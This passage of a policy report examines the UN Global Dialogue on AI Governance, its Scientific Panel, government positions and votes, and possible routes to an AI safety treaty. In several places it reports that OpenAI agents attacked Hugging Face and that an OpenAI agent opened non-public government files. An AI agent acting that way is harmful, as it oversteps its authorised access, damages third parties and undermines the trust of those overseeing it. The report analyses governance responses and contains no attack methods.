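States created the Dialogue as a platform to "discuss international cooperation" and share best practices and lessons learned. They wanted it to help AI contribute to the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030, and to narrow digital divides. The UN General Assembly listed seven topics for it. The first is "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems, and another covers "robust human oversight", so a chair could raise loss of control under either. The list includes the development of open AI models but does not mention frontier AI, weapons or catastrophe.

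The resolution's preamble excludes military AI, and states tightened that exclusion as they negotiated. In the UN General Assembly's draft of June 2025, it covered only the resolution itself, so a delegate could have argued that everyone was free to raise military AI because the resolution did not address it. By 17 July, the next draft also limited "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue" to the non-military domain, and that wording survived.

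The line between civilian and military uses is hard to draw for frontier AI because companies sell the same model to hospitals and armies. The Dialogue presumably covers a terrorist who uses a commercial chatbot to design a virus, but not a state weapons laboratory that uses the same chatbot. Excluding military uses does little harm in a discussion, but it would matter much more in a treaty, because a government could exempt a model by handing it to the defence ministry.

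The process can produce four kinds of text, and none creates a legal obligation for any state.

| Text | Who writes it | Which governments have to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific Panel's annual report | The Panel's 40 experts | None |
| Summary of each session | The two Co-Chairs | None |
| Common understandings, 2027 only | The Co-Chairs, through consultations with governments | Those taking part in the consultations |
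| Decision on whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue | The General Assembly | All by consensus, or a majority in a vote |

It is less clear how long the Dialogue will last. Tanner and colleagues reported that participants at the private meeting in July 2026 contrasted the Panel's three-year remit with the Dialogue's, which they said was to convene "only once more". That is roughly right in practice, but in the resolution states decided to convene the Dialogue "annually" and set no end date. They named venues only for 2026 and 2027, and added that the Assembly "may" decide whether to continue it when it reviews the Global Digital Compact at its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027.

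If the Assembly decided nothing, supporters could argue that the yearly meetings continue, while opponents could argue that they need a new decision. Opponents would have the easier position, because a meeting can't take place without a venue. The Panel is also less secure than the participants implied. The three-year term applies to each of its experts, while the Panel's own terms of reference come up in the same review as the Dialogue's.

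The Center on International Cooperation puts that review in September 2027, four months after the second Dialogue, which fits the resolution, although Tanner and colleagues write that the two will coincide. The gap gives governments time to turn whatever they agree on in May into a proposal for the Assembly.

### The Geneva session and its summary

Attendance figures for Geneva vary widely. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports delegations from 163 countries. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* repeats that figure and adds more than 3,000 participants, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports over 4,200 people from more than 170 countries, and *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), on the law blog EJIL: Talk!, gives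 the same number of people from "nearly 170 States". Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* has the lowest count, which it attributes to the chairs, of 2,200 participants from over 100 countries.

Nobody has publicly reconciled these numbers. The higher ones may count badges rather than delegations, since the head of the International Telecommunication Union said on the first afternoon that she thought 170 countries had collected their badges (United Nations' *AI opportunities and implications*). The safest figure for governments is 163, which the UN was still using in November. So about 30 member states seem to have sent nobody, although Tanner and colleagues describe all 193 as sitting at the same table.

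The programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists nearly 15 hours of sessions. Opening speeches, national statements and the presentation of the Panel's report took up less than six of those hours. Four thematic discussions, held two at a time, took up another five. The three-hour discussion on safety ran at the same time as the one on human rights, so delegates interested in both had to choose. The safety discussion was titled "Safe, secure and trustworthy AI: interoperability and compatibility of approaches". An official from the UN's intellectual property agency opened it by explaining how different national systems could work together, which is a very different question from whether anyone can control a frontier model.

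After a panel discussion in each session, people who had signed up in advance read out their remarks. The thematic sessions were better than the "two days of scripted national statements" that Camelli and de Mooij had warned against in January, but a speaking list still gives people little chance to answer one another.

The Co-Chairs released their 18-page summary on 8 September. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out the four "areas of emerging convergence" they observed:

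- AI holds promise for development, provided that people weigh its opportunities against its risks and that countries build capacity as well as gaining access.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still shape which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so investment and cooperation are essential.
- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, need attention throughout the life of an AI system.
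- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN's universal membership makes it a distinctive place to work on it together.

None of the four points mentions frontier AI, loss of control, weapons, model testing or incident reporting. They treat risk as something to weigh against opportunity, and the only specific harms they mention are those to children. A subject's absence from the four points means that the chairs did not see governments converging on it, but someone may still have raised it in Geneva, since 18 pages have room for much more than four points. The chairs also had no reason to include the attack on Hugging Face, which began after the session closed.

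Panellists in the human rights discussion wanted principles turned into "concrete obligations, safeguards and red lines", eTrade for all reported. The Center on International Cooperation quotes the chairs as acknowledging that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". "Institutional forms" presumably includes whether there should be a treaty or an agency at all.

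The EJIL: Talk! post by three legal scholars reviews the national statements and finds very little about which forum should keep AI from becoming a risk to peace or security. It suggests that one theme could produce commitments, which is wider access to AI technology together with the ability to govern it. Such commitments would be worth having, but they would also spread capable systems more widely, so they can't replace an agreement on safety.

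### What companies and civil society can do

Companies, universities and campaign groups could register for Geneva through an accreditation process, but nobody could attend in a purely personal capacity. They could send written submissions, speak, and apply to co-chair a thematic discussion with a government. For example, Gabon's digital economy minister co-chaired one session with Rashid Khan, co-founder of the software company Yellow.ai. Hindustan Times listed senior people from Microsoft, Google and Infosys among the participants (*Innovation exists everywhere, opportunity does not*).

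Khan told his session that governments, industry and civil society had met "on equal footing", which was a fair description of the discussion. But the common understandings of 2027 will come from "intergovernmental consultations", which only have to take others' contributions "into account". Claire Melamed of the UN Foundation defended that arrangement before the session, telling Hindustan Times that elected governments should set priorities and legislate, while companies and civil society advise on the trade-offs.

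The best reason to include companies in the talks is that they know things governments don't. Only OpenAI had the records that explained why its agents attacked Hugging Face. But a public meeting is a poor place to get such records. Tanner and colleagues report that participants in the July meeting suggested separating what developers should tell everyone from what they should tell only institutions and evaluators. The UN streams the Dialogue online, so developers can use it only for what they should tell everyone.

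In the final plenary, a panellist who works with AI companies in Silicon Valley argued that countries should standardise how they evaluate models but let rules on deployment vary by industry (United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*). This distinction is useful for treaty drafters. The panellist also wanted governments to create incentives for responsible companies, which is reasonable, but also what one would expect the industry to ask for.

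Companies would keep lobbying even if the Dialogue excluded them. In July 2026 the International Telecommunication Union and its partners launched a commission of about 44 members, including heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic. At the Dialogue, other governments and campaigners can at least hear what the companies want and respond.

States gave the Dialogue and the Panel no new UN funds. They encouraged companies, foundations and other donors to contribute, on condition that the contributions are made public. The rule for the Panel's experts is weaker, because they must disclose their conflicts of interest but the resolution doesn't require anyone to publish the disclosures.

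Openness becomes an obstacle once governments start to bargain. A diplomat who reveals on a webcast that her government could accept a weaker inspection clause has already conceded it. When the Council of Europe drafted its AI treaty, governments moved the work in early 2023 to a group that excluded civil society, reportedly because the United States did not want to disclose its negotiating positions. Campaigners objected, with some reason, because drafters meeting in private can also trade away safeguards without outsiders noticing until it is too late.

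A sensible compromise is to discuss the problem in public, draft in private, and publish drafts for comment. Resolution 79/325 could accommodate this, but it leaves publishing drafts for comment to the chairs, so Bąk and colleagues wanted a formal route for outside evidence to enter the deliberations. Civil society groups also wrote to the first Co-Chairs in April 2026 about their place in the process (Derechos Digitales, *Multistakeholder Participation in the United Nations Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

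Civil society groups seem to have had modest influence on the text so far. The Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* shows that they wanted the record of one thematic discussion to reaffirm the mandate of the UN's human rights office. The four areas of convergence include human rights but do not mention the office.

### What has to happen by May 2027

Ambassadors Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea will chair the second Dialogue and have until 3 May to prepare it. It will take place alongside a yearly UN forum on science and technology for development.

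The chairs have a lot of freedom over the common understandings because the resolution sets no length, format, deadline or voting rule for them. It does ask governments to "agree", so the chairs will almost certainly seek consensus, which would let any participating government block a sentence it dislikes. The chairs could still publish that sentence in their own summary.

Work can begin before the session starts. The first chairs held six months of consultations before Geneva, and more than 500 of the written submissions asked for the process to continue afterwards, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI*. For anyone who wants a treaty, the most useful result would be a sentence that the Assembly could copy into a resolution during the September review, such as "Governments should consider how developers report serious loss of control."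 A general statement that AI should be safe would give the Assembly nothing to act on.

### A treaty through the General Assembly

A UN press release carried by EIN Presswire said that Tammsaar, the Estonian chair of the first Dialogue, hoped it would "spark AI's San Francisco moment". In San Francisco in 1945, 50 governments completed the UN Charter, a binding treaty, in two months. But the great powers had already prepared a draft, and the governments arrived with instructions to finish it. The General Assembly would have to give the Dialogue a draft and similar instructions, since it has neither.

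The Assembly starts treaty negotiations by adopting a resolution that sets up a negotiating committee of all member states. Any government can propose such a resolution at any time, without the Dialogue's approval. Diplomats prefer consensus, but a majority of those voting is enough, or two-thirds if the Assembly treats the matter as an important question under the Charter. States opened the negotiations on the Cybercrime Convention in December 2019 with 79 votes in favour, 60 against and 33 abstentions. The United States and the European Union opposed the resolution but then took part in the negotiations.

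The Dialogue could help most when a government proposes talks on, say, a ban on AI help with biological weapons. That government has to persuade the others that the subject is ready for negotiation, and language agreed at the Dialogue in May 2027 would be good evidence. The Panel's chairs can also brief the Assembly up to twice a year, so new findings don't have to wait for the next Dialogue.

The committee then needs rules, and its voting rule can decide the outcome. The cybercrime negotiators had to try for consensus but could fall back on a two-thirds vote, so no single government could block the text. At their last session, in August 2024, Iran called votes on deleting several human rights safeguards, lost, and then let the whole text pass. The possibility of a vote probably made consensus easier to reach.

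The drafters would then have to answer questions that a declaration can avoid, such as what counts as "help" and who judges a breach. They could use the Panel's definitions and the Dialogue's reporting format, if either exists by then.

When the committee finishes, the Assembly adopts the text and opens it for signature. Adoption binds no state, even if all 193 members vote for it. A state that signs must not do anything that would defeat the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to join, but it doesn't yet have to carry out the treaty's terms.

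A state becomes fully bound when it ratifies the treaty, which it does under its own law. In the United States, the president needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all 100 are present. A president who favoured an AI treaty could therefore sign it and still fail to get it ratified. Congress would probably also have to pass a law before the government could punish a company for breaking the ban.

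The drafters could let the treaty take effect after 40 ratifications, as in the Cybercrime Convention, but it might then take effect without the United States and China. Or they could require both countries to ratify first. This would reassure each that the other was bound, but would also let either one block the treaty. The nuclear test ban treaty of 1996 has still not taken effect because some of the 44 named states that must ratify it have not done so.

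The timeline is discouraging. If the Assembly opened talks in December 2027, soon after the Compact review, states would adopt a text in late 2032 at the pace of the cybercrime talks. At the pace of the climate convention, which took about 17 months, they would adopt one in the spring of 2029, and ratification would still have to follow. An Assembly majority that wanted to move faster could open the talks now, without waiting for the Dialogue.

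### A treaty outside the UN

States can also negotiate a treaty outside the Assembly. Any group of governments can call a conference, decide whom to invite, write its own voting rules and open the treaty to all states. After UN arms talks failed to ban anti-personnel landmines, Canada invited willing governments in October 1996 to negotiate a ban. They signed the treaty in December 1997, but the United States, Russia and China have never joined.

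The landmine treaty was negotiated quickly, but some governments stayed out of it, because the organisers did not have to satisfy those that wanted to keep the weapon. That trade-off was arguably worth making, since a landmine ban saves lives in each country that obeys it. But a frontier AI treaty without the United States and China would restrain almost none of the companies it was meant for.

One binding AI treaty already exists outside the UN, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI. It opened for signature in September 2024, after negotiations that also included the United States, Japan and nine other non-members. It requires parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when AI is used, but it sets no limits on model capabilities. It also excludes national defence and lets each party choose how to deal with risks from private companies. Governments could build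 on it, but they would need to add frontier AI safety, which it largely leaves out.

The Dialogue has no formal link to this route, but it could be useful. The host of a conference needs to know which governments would come and what they would sign, and national statements in May 2027 would be an easy way to find out. The conference could also adopt the Dialogue's definitions, which would make it easier for governments to join later because they would have helped write at least part of the text.

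### A Security Council decision

The quickest route is a Security Council decision, which no country has to ratify. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the Council can order measures once it determines that there is a threat to international peace. Every UN member has agreed in advance to carry out such orders. The decision needs nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France.

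The Council has used this power to write general rules. The most relevant example is resolution 1540 of April 2004, which required every state to adopt and enforce laws that stop "non-State actors", such as terrorists and smugglers, from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control the related materials. The Council adopted it unanimously, seven months after President George W. Bush proposed the idea. The duties applied at once, even to states that had never joined the weapons treaties.

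Security Council Resolution 1540 already covers part of the running example. States must forbid anyone to "assist" a non-state actor in making a biological weapon, so a company that knowingly built a model to help terrorists make one would break laws that every country should have, but a company whose public chatbot gave the same help by accident probably would not. The Council could close that gap with a new resolution requiring each state to make developers test whether a model gives such help before they release it.

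Such a rule would share weaknesses with resolution 1540, adopted in 2004. That resolution's committee reviews national reports and arranges assistance, but it cannot inspect laboratories or punish a state that does nothing. Many governments also resented having 15 states legislate for everyone. They would resent it more for AI, since three of the five states with a veto have major AI companies.

The Security Council veto is the harder limit. Resolution 1540 passed because it targeted terrorists and required the permanent members to give up nothing they wanted. A rule against AI help for terrorists might pass for the same reason. The United States would see a cap on what frontier developers may train as a limit on American power, even though the cap would technically also restrain non-state actors, since the developers are private companies. Either the United States or China could veto it.

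A member state can bring a matter to the Council, and so can the Secretary-General if he or she thinks it may threaten international peace. Either could cite the Panel's work as evidence of a threat. The Dialogue's chairs have no special power to bring a matter there. The Council can also discuss military AI, which the Dialogue cannot, so a government worried about another country's armed forces losing control of AI would have to go to the Council or one of the UN's disarmament bodies.

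## What governments want from the UN on AI

None of these routes can produce a treaty unless governments want one. AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches at the General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, compared with five speeches four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). But that count treats a speech asking for cheap computing power the same as one asking for limits on OpenAI. A Security Council meeting the same month and the votes that governments have cast on AI since 2024 are better evidence of what they would accept.

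### The Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026

France used its month as president of the Security Council to call a meeting on AI and international security. It first had to explain why AI was the Council's business. According to the Center on International Cooperation, France argued that AI gives more people access to expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry that can do harm as well as good. This is a modest claim, close to the one behind resolution 1540, and a government can accept it without believing that AI systems might escape human control.

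Bengio, Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, spoke first at the Security Council meeting, and all four warned of risks. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, chaired the meeting. He said AI should become more capable only as fast as people learn to understand, assess and control the risks, and urged states to write common rules within the UN (尚 and 谭, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*). Miliband, representing Britain, said of the companies' warnings, "We cannot ignore them because they are right." He wants the G20 to work towards a single set of global safety standards next year (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*).

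Michael Kratsios, head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, answered that worries about control were no reason to pause development or build new global structures. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for a global system of AI governance based on consensus as soon as possible. Russia's deputy ambassador agreed that humans must stay in control of AI but said each state should decide its own controls.

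Three of the Council's five permanent members asked for some kind of common rules or standards, and the other two wanted each country to make its own. Supporters of a treaty might have expected a worse result, but the two that preferred national rules included the United States, where most of the leading developers are based.

### The American case against global governance

The Trump administration objects to the idea of global governance, not just to particular rules. Kratsios told the Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

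Kratsios's first argument is about accountability. Americans can vote out the people who write their laws, but they couldn't vote out a UN regulator. He said that Americans' representatives would regulate on their behalf and told other governments, "You should do the same for your people" (MeriTalk, *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*). At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he had argued that AI governance "must be local" because it should serve the needs of particular people (IANS, *US rejects global AI governance, pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit*, 2026). For example, a country with too few doctors may reasonably accept risks from a medical chatbot that a country with plenty of doctors would refuse.

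He also thinks countries need expertise before they need rules. "You cannot govern technology you do not understand," he said in The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. He wanted the UN to help countries build their own capacity by sharing best practices. The Scientific Panel's finding that most countries can't assess a frontier model supports this view.

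US officials also fear censorship and control. Lauren Lovelace, a counsellor at the US mission to the UN, said in February that the United States would not hand authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. She said such governments want to impose their vision of societies under surveillance (Shorouk News, *الموافقة على لجنة أممية لبحث تأثير الذكاء الاصطناعي رغم اعتراض أمريكا*). In New Delhi, Kratsios warned that rules made in the name of safety increase the danger of "tyrannical control" (Mint, *'US totally rejects global AI governance'*).

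Some evidence supports this fear. Russia has proposed adding "extremism" to the UN's cybercrime treaty, and China wants that treaty to cover AI-generated falsehoods. In the Security Council, Fu told technology companies to counter misinformation and hate speech, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. Many democracies ask companies for the same thing, but the request means something different where the government decides what counts as misinformation. An agency with the legal right to examine a chatbot for dangerous biological information would also have the staff and access to examine it for unwelcome political views, if enough member states later voted to expand its role.

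Caution also has drawbacks. Trump told the General Assembly that many people think AI could become bigger than the Industrial Revolution or the internet. If they are right, a treaty that delays AI by a year also delays any medicines and cheap services it would have brought. Kratsios argued in New Delhi that focusing on "speculative risks" protects dominant companies and shuts out developing countries. A start-up in Nairobi can't afford a department to handle licence applications, as OpenAI can.

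The administration also says openly that it wants to stay ahead of China in AI. Trump said the United States leads "by a lot" and promised to keep that lead. When the US representative objected to the Scientific Panel in February, she called AI one of the technologies that "will determine economic and strategic competition" in this century. A government that believes this will want very strong reasons before it limits its own companies.

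These arguments are strong against a global regulator with broad powers but weaker against a narrow agreement. A treaty that only banned AI help with biological weapons would give no one a reason to examine political speech. Countries that lack expertise have a reason to build it quickly, but that doesn't explain why countries that already have it should wait.

The accountability argument has a more serious flaw, which is that Australia's parliament has little say over how an American company runs its tests in America. Parliament can punish break-ins like the one in June, when an OpenAI agent opened non-public government files, but national laws don't give Australians a vote on the decisions that led to the break-in.

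The Trump administration makes agreements when it can negotiate them itself, such as its incident channel with China. In his 2025 speech to the General Assembly, Trump announced an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system, and said he hoped the UN would play a constructive role. Washington rejects international authority over American companies, but it could still accept a few agreements that don't create such authority.

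### China and Russia

Of the leading AI powers, China speaks most warmly of the UN. At the Geneva Dialogue, its ambassador there, Jia Guide, called for the UN to be the main channel for AI governance, with a focus on capacity-building. He also said countries have a right to choose their own AI products without being forced to take sides (Xinhua, *中方代表在联合国人工智能治理全球对话首次会议上发言*, 2026). In New York, Fu asked for technical standards, better regulation and emergency arrangements, according to CNews' *Китай попытался перехватить контроль над ИИ у США* (2026).

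China would benefit from all of this, because countries that are free to choose their AI products could buy Chinese ones. When Fu criticised "certain major Powers" for defending their lead "through monopoly", he was almost certainly complaining about the United States. He had already done something similar in 2024, when the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on capacity-building with American support. Fu used the occasion to urge Washington to drop its planned curbs on investment in Chinese AI, according to Oneindia's *UN Adopts Resolution with China and US Support*.

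China also asks countries to promote open-source AI. Delangue gave this position some unexpected support by telling the Council that Hugging Face had used a Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents because comparable American tools had more restrictions. Having fewer restrictions helps a company under attack, but it would help an attacker just as much, and a government mainly worried about misuse would be less keen on open models than China is.

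Fu's requests are general enough that China could get everything he asked for without giving up any capability. A consensus-based system would also let China block whatever it disliked. China may still be sincere, since it already regulates AI algorithms and training data at home, but supporting global governance in principle commits it to very little. *Why the US shows little interest in global AI governance* (2026), an opinion article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, is more specific. It suggests that China and the US start with less politically sensitive subjects, such as notifying each other of major AI incidents, comparing methods for evaluating frontier models, and labelling AI-generated content. The article isn't policy, but officials in Beijing are unlikely to disagree strongly with it.

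Russia also wants the UN to have a central role, though for a different purpose. Its deputy ambassador told the Council that dialogue on AI should be inclusive, consensus-based and "intergovernmental", as 尚 and 谭 reported. Companies and campaigners could presumably still attend, but an intergovernmental process would keep them further from decisions than many Western governments want. Since Russia also wants each state to set its own controls, it is closer to the United States than to France on limits.

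Russia is even less willing to discuss military uses. In November 2024, the General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 165 to 2 for a draft resolution encouraging states to address the risks of military AI, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. Only Russia and North Korea voted against it, although it only encouraged voluntary steps and asked the Secretary-General for a report.

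### The Group of 77

The Group of 77, the bloc of 134 developing countries, wants the means to use AI and a say in the rules that govern it. When states set up the Scientific Panel and the Dialogue in August 2025, Iraq said on the group's behalf that AI could transform public services, schools and health care, but only if developing countries had equitable access and a full part in shaping its governance. It added that others should not mistake the group's "considerable flexibility" in the negotiations for a willingness to give up its priorities, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

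The group is open to international rules. In February 2026 Uruguay repeated its call for "comprehensive international frameworks" that include developing countries fairly. That is more ambitious than anything Washington would accept, but the ambition is mostly about including developing countries. The group will probably ask treaty supporters who count on its votes what a treaty on frontier models would do for clinics and schools.

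The written submissions that Tanner and colleagues described support the same conclusion, since governments put capacity-building first and most other groups put safety first. The submissions were voluntary, so they may not be representative, and a government that put capacity-building first may still have cared a great deal about safety. Putting capacity-building first also makes sense for most governments, because their citizens are missing out on the benefits of AI now, while companies in two other countries control most of the danger.

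The groups that rank safety first can argue for it in every session of the multi-stakeholder dialogue, but they won't have a vote on the common understandings in 2027.

Poor countries also have trouble taking part. When Zambia explained its abstention in November 2026, it noted that nobody had secured the money for developing countries to participate meaningfully in the second Dialogue. A ministry that can't afford to send a delegation to New York for two days is unlikely to send one to years of treaty talks.

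### The European Union, Britain and France

The European Union has throughout prioritized the Panel's scientific independence and a place for companies and civil society in the Dialogue. Roberto Viola, a senior European Commission official, told the Geneva session that involving all these groups was "equally important" to having every UN member present, according to the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026).

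The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks if they want to sell in Europe. European companies complain that the rules put them at a disadvantage, so the EU has a commercial reason as well as a safety reason to want similar rules elsewhere. At the UN, though, it has mostly asked for shared knowledge and discussion, and has pushed less for a treaty.

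France goes further, as Barrot's speech showed. Britain has been more interested in standards and procedure. In February its representative urged the Panel's members to agree on how they would use evidence and handle differences of opinion, and to publish what they agreed. Five months later, Tucker and colleagues criticised the Panel for failing to explain how it had settled disputes, so the British advice was sound.

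### What the votes show

| Date | Text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI | Consensus |
| July 2024 | Chinese resolution on capacity-building | Consensus |
| November 2024 | Draft on military AI, in committee | 165 for, 2 against, 6 abstentions |
| August 2025 | Resolution 79/325, creating the Panel and the Dialogue | Consensus |
| February 2026 | Appointment of the Panel's 40 experts | 117 for, 2 against, 2 abstentions |
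| November 2026 | Russian draft on the Panel and the Dialogue, in committee | 79 for, 57 against, 47 abstentions |

In August 2025, the United States let resolution 79/325 on AI pass without asking for a vote. It was willing to oppose a text alone, since at the same meeting it cast the only vote against one on the UN's cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics.

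Six months later, the United States had changed its approach, and it asked for a recorded vote when the Assembly met on 12 February 2026 to appoint the Panel's experts. It called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). Only Paraguay joined it in voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to the Russian expert, whom it linked to a state-owned bank.

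America's allies in Europe and Asia voted for the Panel, as did Russia and China. The 117 votes in favor came from about 60% of the UN's members because 72 countries didn't vote, but the result was not close. The United States can't stop the UN from studying AI, but its ability to ignore the findings matters more for a treaty.

On 24 November 2026, Russia's draft went to the Second Committee, where all UN members discuss economic and financial questions. In its title, Russia offered support for the work of the Panel and the Dialogue. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the draft, and Brazil, China, Egypt, India, Iran and Qatar were among the countries that voted for it, according to Nakanune.ru's *Комитет ООН поддержал российскую резолюцию по регулированию ИИ* (2026).

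The draft's 13 paragraphs affirm the UN's central role in discussing non-military AI. They also call for respect for human rights at every stage of an AI system's use, wider access for developing countries, and an end to monopolies held by a few countries and corporations (Sputnik, *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative*, 2026). None of these points would limit what a frontier developer may train.

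Reports differ on the number of abstentions, though the difference doesn't affect the outcome. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives 47, citing the UN's press release, while Russian outlets, including 72news.ru in *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026), give 42.

The United States and the EU voted against the draft. The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the EU, complained that it departed from an earlier commitment and was meant to influence a separate UN digital process before governments had discussed the substance.

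Ireland probably meant the September 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, which is to draw on the second Dialogue's common understandings. CADE Project's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* calls that provision the most significant change in the final draft of resolution 79/325. A Russian text that set out priorities in 2026 would have preceded the review.

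Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural, and Britain said the vote proved there was no consensus. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said Western countries were using "various pretexts" to delay decisions, especially on sharing technology, Sputnik reported. He may be partly right, since a government that also dislikes the content may find it easier to object to the procedure. But the EU had good reason to be suspicious when Russia offered to look after the Panel and the Dialogue, because the EU had supported both from the start.

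It would be a mistake to count the 57 governments as opponents of UN work on AI, because at least 55 of them had not opposed the Panel in February. The 79 votes in favour are also weak evidence of support for a treaty. Mexico voted yes but asked everyone to respect the existing mandates of the Panel and the Dialogue. More than 55 of the Group of 77's 134 members did not vote yes, since some of the yes votes came from outside the group.

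The full Assembly is due to vote on the draft in December 2026. The same countries vote there, so it will probably pass by a similar margin. Governments' failure to agree on a text about supporting the Dialogue is a bad sign for the Co-Chairs of the second Dialogue, who have until May to find points that all governments can accept.

### Subjects most states could accept

No government has yet had to vote on a specific limit for frontier AI, so any estimate of how governments would vote has to rely on their speeches and what they have already signed.

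A ban on AI help for terrorists seeking biological weapons is the easiest measure to agree on. Amodei presented it to the Council as one that all countries could support, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Russia and the United States would insist on enforcing the ban through their own laws, and objections would start when someone proposed checking whether those laws worked.

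Most states could probably also accept a common definition of a serious AI incident and a voluntary way to report one. Altman, Bengio and Amodei all asked for this, and Miliband wanted countries to be better prepared for AI accidents. The United States and China have already agreed to tell each other about incidents. States would be more likely to disagree about who receives the reports. The United States might share them with a few governments but refuse to send them to a UN office.

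Governments should find it even easier to agree to compare methods for testing models, because this fits Kratsios's idea of sharing best practices and is on the Global Times list. Child protection has even wider support, though it does not address catastrophic risk.

A proposal for an international licence for frontier models, a cap on the computing power used to train them, or a UN inspectorate would fail for now. The United States has rejected all measures of this kind, and Russia wants controls to stay national. China has called for stronger governance, but that doesn't commit it to any of the three. Other governments could outvote the United States in the General Assembly, as they did in February, but the vote wouldn't bind it.

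States would also split over rules on misinformation, which many Western governments would see as censorship, and over any duty to share technology. Even a safety treaty could fail if its sponsors added clauses on either issue to win votes.

### Trading access for safety

Developing countries want technology, and people worried about catastrophic risk want safety commitments, so a trade looks natural. Rich countries would provide computing power, models and training, and in return every country would accept limits on dangerous AI.

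Most of the countries asking for access don't build frontier AI, which makes a deal difficult. If Zambia promised not to train a dangerous frontier model, it would give up something it can't do anyway. The United States and China would have to share their technology and limit their own companies, and in return they would get only promises from countries that pose little danger today.

Developing countries could offer to outlaw misuse, secure their data centres, report incidents and, most importantly, refuse to let companies sell untested models to their citizens. India and Brazil are large enough markets that such a refusal would hurt the companies. Developing countries' promises would also become more valuable as AI capability spreads, so it might be wise to get them early.

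But developing countries can already get technology without making such promises. In New Delhi, Kratsios promoted an American programme for exporting AI, backed by several US finance agencies, and a "Tech Corps" of volunteers to help other governments use it. In June, Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, told partners that governments should approach AI "through the lens of opportunity" and not mainly through restriction, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). China offers open models that anyone can download for free.

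If only one of Washington and Beijing attached safety conditions to its technology, customers could turn to the other. Offering technology in exchange for safety commitments therefore works only if both set the same conditions, which they would have to agree on first.

The kind of access matters too. A company that runs its model on its own servers can cut off a whole country as easily as a single dangerous user, and developing countries want to escape that dependence. Publishing the weights would free them from it, but would also bring the risk of misuse that the Scientific Panel warned about.

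A smaller bargain is more plausible. Countries with testing expertise would train and equip evaluators in countries that lack it, and in return those countries would pass laws against misuse and report serious incidents. The Group of 77 and China could call this capacity-building, and it matches the United States' stated wish that countries build their own expertise. Russia would keep its controls national. The arrangement would let more governments judge for themselves whether frontier developers should be slowed down, though it would not itself slow any of them. The United States might still refuse to let the UN run it, and so far no government has offered to pay for it.

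## What earlier talks on dangerous technologies produced

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries gave up the right to build nuclear weapons in return for a right to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate on disarmament. That treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention both came out of UN-linked talks, and inspectors check compliance with both. Talks on biological weapons produced a treaty without inspectors, and talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, have not produced a treaty.

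| | Nuclear non-proliferation | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who drafted | The US and the Soviet Union, with changes from other states | A Geneva conference of about 40 states, helped by US-Soviet deals | Britain, then the US and the Soviet Union | Experts from the parties to an existing convention |
| Decision rule | Consensus in committee, then a vote in the General Assembly | Consensus | Consensus in committee, then a vote in the General Assembly | Consensus among 128 parties |
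| First talks to entry into force | About 5 years (1965–1970) | 29 years (1968–1997) | 7 years (1968–1975) | No treaty after 12 years of talks |
| Holdouts | India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan; North Korea announced its withdrawal | Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan | A few, including Egypt and Israel | Russia and the US oppose binding rules |
| Inspection | International Atomic Energy Agency | Its own inspectorate in The Hague | None | None agreed |
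| Industry's part | Feared spying and won narrower inspections | Helped design and try out inspections | US drug companies resisted inspections | Little visible part |

The number of years depends on where one starts counting. The nuclear figure is counted from the first American draft, but Ireland had raised the idea at the UN in 1958.

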